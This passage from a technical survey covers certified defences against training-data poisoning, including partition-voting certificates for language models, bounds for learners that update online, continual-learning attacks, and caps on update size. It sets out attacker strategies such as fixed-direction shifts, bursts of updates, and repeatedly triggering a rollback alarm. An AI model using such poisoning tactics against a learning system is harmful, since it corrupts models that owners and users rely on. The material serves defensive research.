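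Certificates are much larger when attackers can change only labels. All the models can then share features learned from the unlabelled images. With 1,000 partitions, Levine and Feizi's median certificate for CIFAR-10 rose to 392 label changes, at 89.02% accuracy. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) tightens such certificates by examining how each model responds to changed labels. It finds that a few robust models can outperform a very large number of partitions, but its exact method applies only to sufficiently wide networks.

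Adding a gate can invalidate the proof. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the method to data whose items depend on one another, provided no item's value affects which partition another item enters. A fixed gate that scores each input separately meets this condition, but a gate refitted on the whole stream does not, because one accepted input can change which inputs reach every model. The owner can avoid this by fitting a separate gate within each partition, since each gate then counts as part of that partition's learner.

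The certificate also covers a total number of poisoned inputs rather than a share of the training data. If 500 models keep learning from a stream and an attacker gets ten inputs accepted each day, the total exceeds 250, the largest possible certificate, within a month. To keep the guarantee, the owner has to retrain on recent data or otherwise completely remove the influence of old inputs.

### Votes on generated text

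Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, apply the vote to language models. They certify two properties separately because many changes to an answer are harmless. An answer is *stable* if poison cannot change any of its tokens, and *valid* if poison cannot produce a particular harmful output.

One study split 50,000 examples of software tool use among 500 copies of a language model with about a billion parameters. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the ensemble call a different valid tool. This is almost the maximum for 500 models, so nearly all of them agreed. But models can agree on a wrong call, and the ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before training. Running all the copies in turn on one graphics processor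 increased the response time from 0.3 to 150 seconds. Running them in parallel could remove the delay but not the extra computation.

Ghitu and Wicker obtained smaller certificates for models trained on human preferences between answers, where they used only 20 partitions. With simple voting on OLMo-1B, they certified that one poisoned example would leave the first token unchanged for 94.64% of prompts. With nine, the figure was 45.54%, and the guaranteed stable part of an answer averaged only half a token.

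The same ensembles did well against an actual attack that altered 10% of the preference data. In one of the worst cases, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.73% of the time against the ensemble. At that level of poisoning, almost certainly every partition contained some poisoned data, so the certificate does not explain this result. The test used one existing attack, and an attacker who designed the poison to win the ensemble's vote might succeed more often.

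### Attackers who react to each update

Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, certified learners that update after every input. With a fixed probability $\epsilon$, the next input comes from an attacker who has watched the model's whole history. The attacker may send any point in an allowed set $\mathcal{A}$, which represents what the gate accepts. If $\theta'$ is the model after the next update and $\ell_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss that the attacker wants to raise, the long-run average of that loss is at most

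$$\sup_{\theta,\; z\in\mathcal{A}} \Big\{ \mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta')] - \lambda(\theta) + \ell_{\text{adv}}(\theta) \Big\}$$

for any function $\lambda$ of the parameters. Over a long run the changes in $\lambda$ cancel, since each update starts from the value where the last one ended, and only the loss remains. The owner looks for the $\lambda$ that gives the lowest bound.

Suppose a learner estimates the mean of one-dimensional honest data, which has mean zero and variance one, by moving its estimate 0.1% of the way towards each input. The attacker supplies 5% of the inputs, and the gate accepts anything within 10 units of zero. Choosing $\lambda(\theta) = 1000\,\theta^2$ gives a bound of about 0.256 on the average squared error, or a typical distance of 0.51 from the true mean. An attacker who ignores the model and always sends 10 reaches a distance of about 0.50, so an attacker gains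 almost nothing here by watching the model. Halving the gate's radius would roughly halve the distance.

Bose and colleagues used the bound to choose learning rates and regularisation strengths for linear classifiers. They chose the settings on related tasks, such as telling the digit 4 from 9, then tested them on new ones, such as telling 1 from 7, with 1% to 5% poison. The effect of the attacks they tried always stayed below the certificate. They also tested a simple reward model, which scores a language model's answers using fixed text features, and found that poor settings left it vulnerable.

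They also tried adding random noise to the updates, and report that this greatly reduced the error in a 20-dimensional test of mean estimation. This is surprising because the update is linear, so the noise adds variance without cancelling the attacker's push. The noise may have misled an attacker who always pushed the estimate further from the true mean in whatever direction it was already off. It would not weaken an attack that kept pushing in one fixed direction.

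The guarantee covers the average over an unlimited run, not the worst moment. A collapse lasting 1,000 updates in a million would barely change the average, even if people relied on the model at the time. The theory also assumes that the honest distribution stays the same and poison arrives at random at a constant rate. Bose and colleagues worked out practical bounds only for mean estimation and linear classifiers.

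### Poison in a sequence of tasks

In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) ask when a model that learns one task after another can still converge to the right answer. They classify attacks by how many tasks are poisoned, how large each change may be, and whether the changes have a consistent direction (a shift) or average out to zero. They call the size of the changes unbounded if it grows at least in proportion to the number of tasks.

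| Poisoned tasks | Size of each change | Direction | Convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant share | Bounded | Shifted | No guarantee possible |
| A constant share | Unbounded | Either | No guarantee possible |
| A fixed number | Unbounded | Either | Guaranteed with verification |
| A constant share | Bounded | Averages out | Guaranteed |

These results cover learners that use regularisation to stay close to their previous parameters. The first row holds because an attacker can add the same amount $\Delta$ to every label. A learner that follows the data then ends up $\Delta$ away from the truth, and a learner that does not follow the data never corrects its initial error. The harm can still be limited without a guarantee. If the attacker shifts only 5% of the tasks, a learner that weights all tasks equally ends up $0.05\,\Delta$ away.

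Hu and Duan's verification defence is for attacks on a fixed number of tasks. A large jump in the parameters can occur because the latest task is poisoned or because a clean task is correcting earlier damage. The defence therefore combines the last two updates so that the effect of the model's earlier state cancels, leaving a score that depends almost entirely on the last two tasks. If the score rises far above its recent average, the system discards both updates and restores the model it had before them.

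For linear regression with poisoned labels, they proved that the expected squared error after $T$ tasks is at most on the order of

$$\frac{K^2}{\delta\,T}$$

where $K$ is the number of poisoned tasks and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of a false alarm during the run. Twice as many poisoned tasks therefore require about four times as many tasks in total for the same bound. The bound shrinks to zero if $K$ stays fixed, but if the attacker poisons a tenth of all tasks, it grows with $T$ and guarantees nothing. If the random noise in honest data has thin tails, $K$ may also grow, as long as its share of the tasks shrinks towards zero.

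In tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the defence detected every attack when 10 of 100 tasks were poisoned. A run of that length cannot show whether the condition on $K$ holds, because ten poisoned tasks could be either a fixed total or a constant 10% share. The tests also used a simpler alarm than the one in the proof.

Because the defence discards two tasks at a time, an attacker who poisons every second task and triggers the alarm each time may prevent the model from ever learning anything. The defence also stores matrices that describe the curvature of the loss. These matrices hold about $3p^2$ numbers for a model with $p$ parameters, or three trillion for a million parameters, although a cruder approximation needs only a few million.

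### Capping each update

A neural network that updates continuously falls outside most of these proofs, but its owner can still limit how far the parameters move. Suppose attackers supply 5% of the updates, the learner caps each update at a length of 0.01, and the honest updates have no net drift. After 100,000 updates, the attackers have made 5,000 of them, and if all push in the same direction, the shift can reach

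$$5{,}000 \times 0.01 = 50$$

The cap slows the attack but never stops it. The owner can add a pull towards a trusted earlier model, which removes a fraction 0.001 of the distance at every step. The attackers push by $0.05 \times 0.01 = 0.0005$ per step on average, so the expected shift settles where the two balance:

$$\frac{0.0005}{0.001} = 0.5$$

Random variation in the honest updates brings the typical total distance to about 0.55. Bose and colleagues' regularisation works the same way, with a pull towards zero. ROID, which keeps mixing in the original parameters, was one of the two least affected test-time adaptation methods among those that Su and colleagues attacked.

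The figure of 0.5 applies when attackers supply 5% of every stretch of about 1,000 updates, roughly the time the pull takes to erase most of a change. Concentrating their updates in a burst has a larger effect, as it does with the share of traffic at a refitted gate. Attackers who supply 1,000 updates in a row can move the model by about 6.3, even though those updates are only 1% of the 100,000.

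The pull also limits how far honest updates can move the model. Even if they all pointed towards a new and better model, they could move the parameters by at most 9.5 units from the trusted one. A pull ten times as strong would limit the attackers to 0.05 units and honest users to 0.95, so the ratio between them would stay the same. The owner can let the model adapt further by replacing the trusted model with the current one from time to time, but this also preserves the attackers' progress. With a replacement every 10,000 updates, the attackers' shift would be about 5 units after 100,000 updates.

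A limit on how far a model's parameters can move does not reliably limit how much its behaviour changes. In a linear model with inputs of length 28, a parameter shift of length 0.5 can change an input's score by up to 14 (0.5 × 28) or leave it unchanged, depending on the shift's direction. A deep network has no such simple formula, and a small change in sensitive parameters can alter many answers. Conversely, in many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten moves the parameters a long way without changing any output. The owner therefore also has to test what the model does.

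### The cost to honest users

Each of these limits has the largest effect on unusual honest data. Suppose 1% of honest inputs come from a new group of users, and the gate rejects 80% of them. This adds only 0.8 percentage points to the overall false positive rate, so an owner who monitors only that rate may not notice. A cap on updates shrinks the updates from unusual examples most, because the model fits these examples badly and their gradients tend to be large. If a partitioned system spreads a class's 500 examples over 500 models, each model gets about one, which is too few to learn the class reliably. The owner should measure rejection and accuracy separately for rare groups, along with how long the system takes to learn a real change.

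### What to build first

The best argument for starting with a gate is that many guarantees depend on one. Steinhardt et al. and Bose et al. both assume a bounded set of accepted inputs. A gate also takes little compute, usually only one score per input. The argument is much weaker if the owner has to fit the gate to data that attackers can influence, as the jump from 4% to 40% error on MNIST-1-7 shows.

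A robust learner still offers protection when the gate accepts a poisoned input. A cap on updates applies to familiar inputs with harmful labels as well as to strange ones, so an attacker who gets past the gate still needs many accepted inputs to move the model far. For a learner that updates continuously, the cap is the better place to start, because it needs no trusted data and because, without it, a single mistake by the gate may do a great deal of damage. But a cap on its own lets attackers choose the direction of every update, and it offers little protection if a small change in the parameters is enough for the attack.

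Some systems should not learn from the public. If errors are serious and honest users' behaviour changes slowly, the owner can train only on data from verified sources and hold everything else for review. This works for any kind of model, and it reduces the attackers' share of the training data instead of limiting what they can do with that share. But the owner gives up fresh data from ordinary users, and attackers will have more reason to target the verified suppliers or the reviewers. If a system has to learn from the public, a small verified collection is still valuable for fitting the gate and testing the model after each update, provided the owner keeps it separate from incoming public data.
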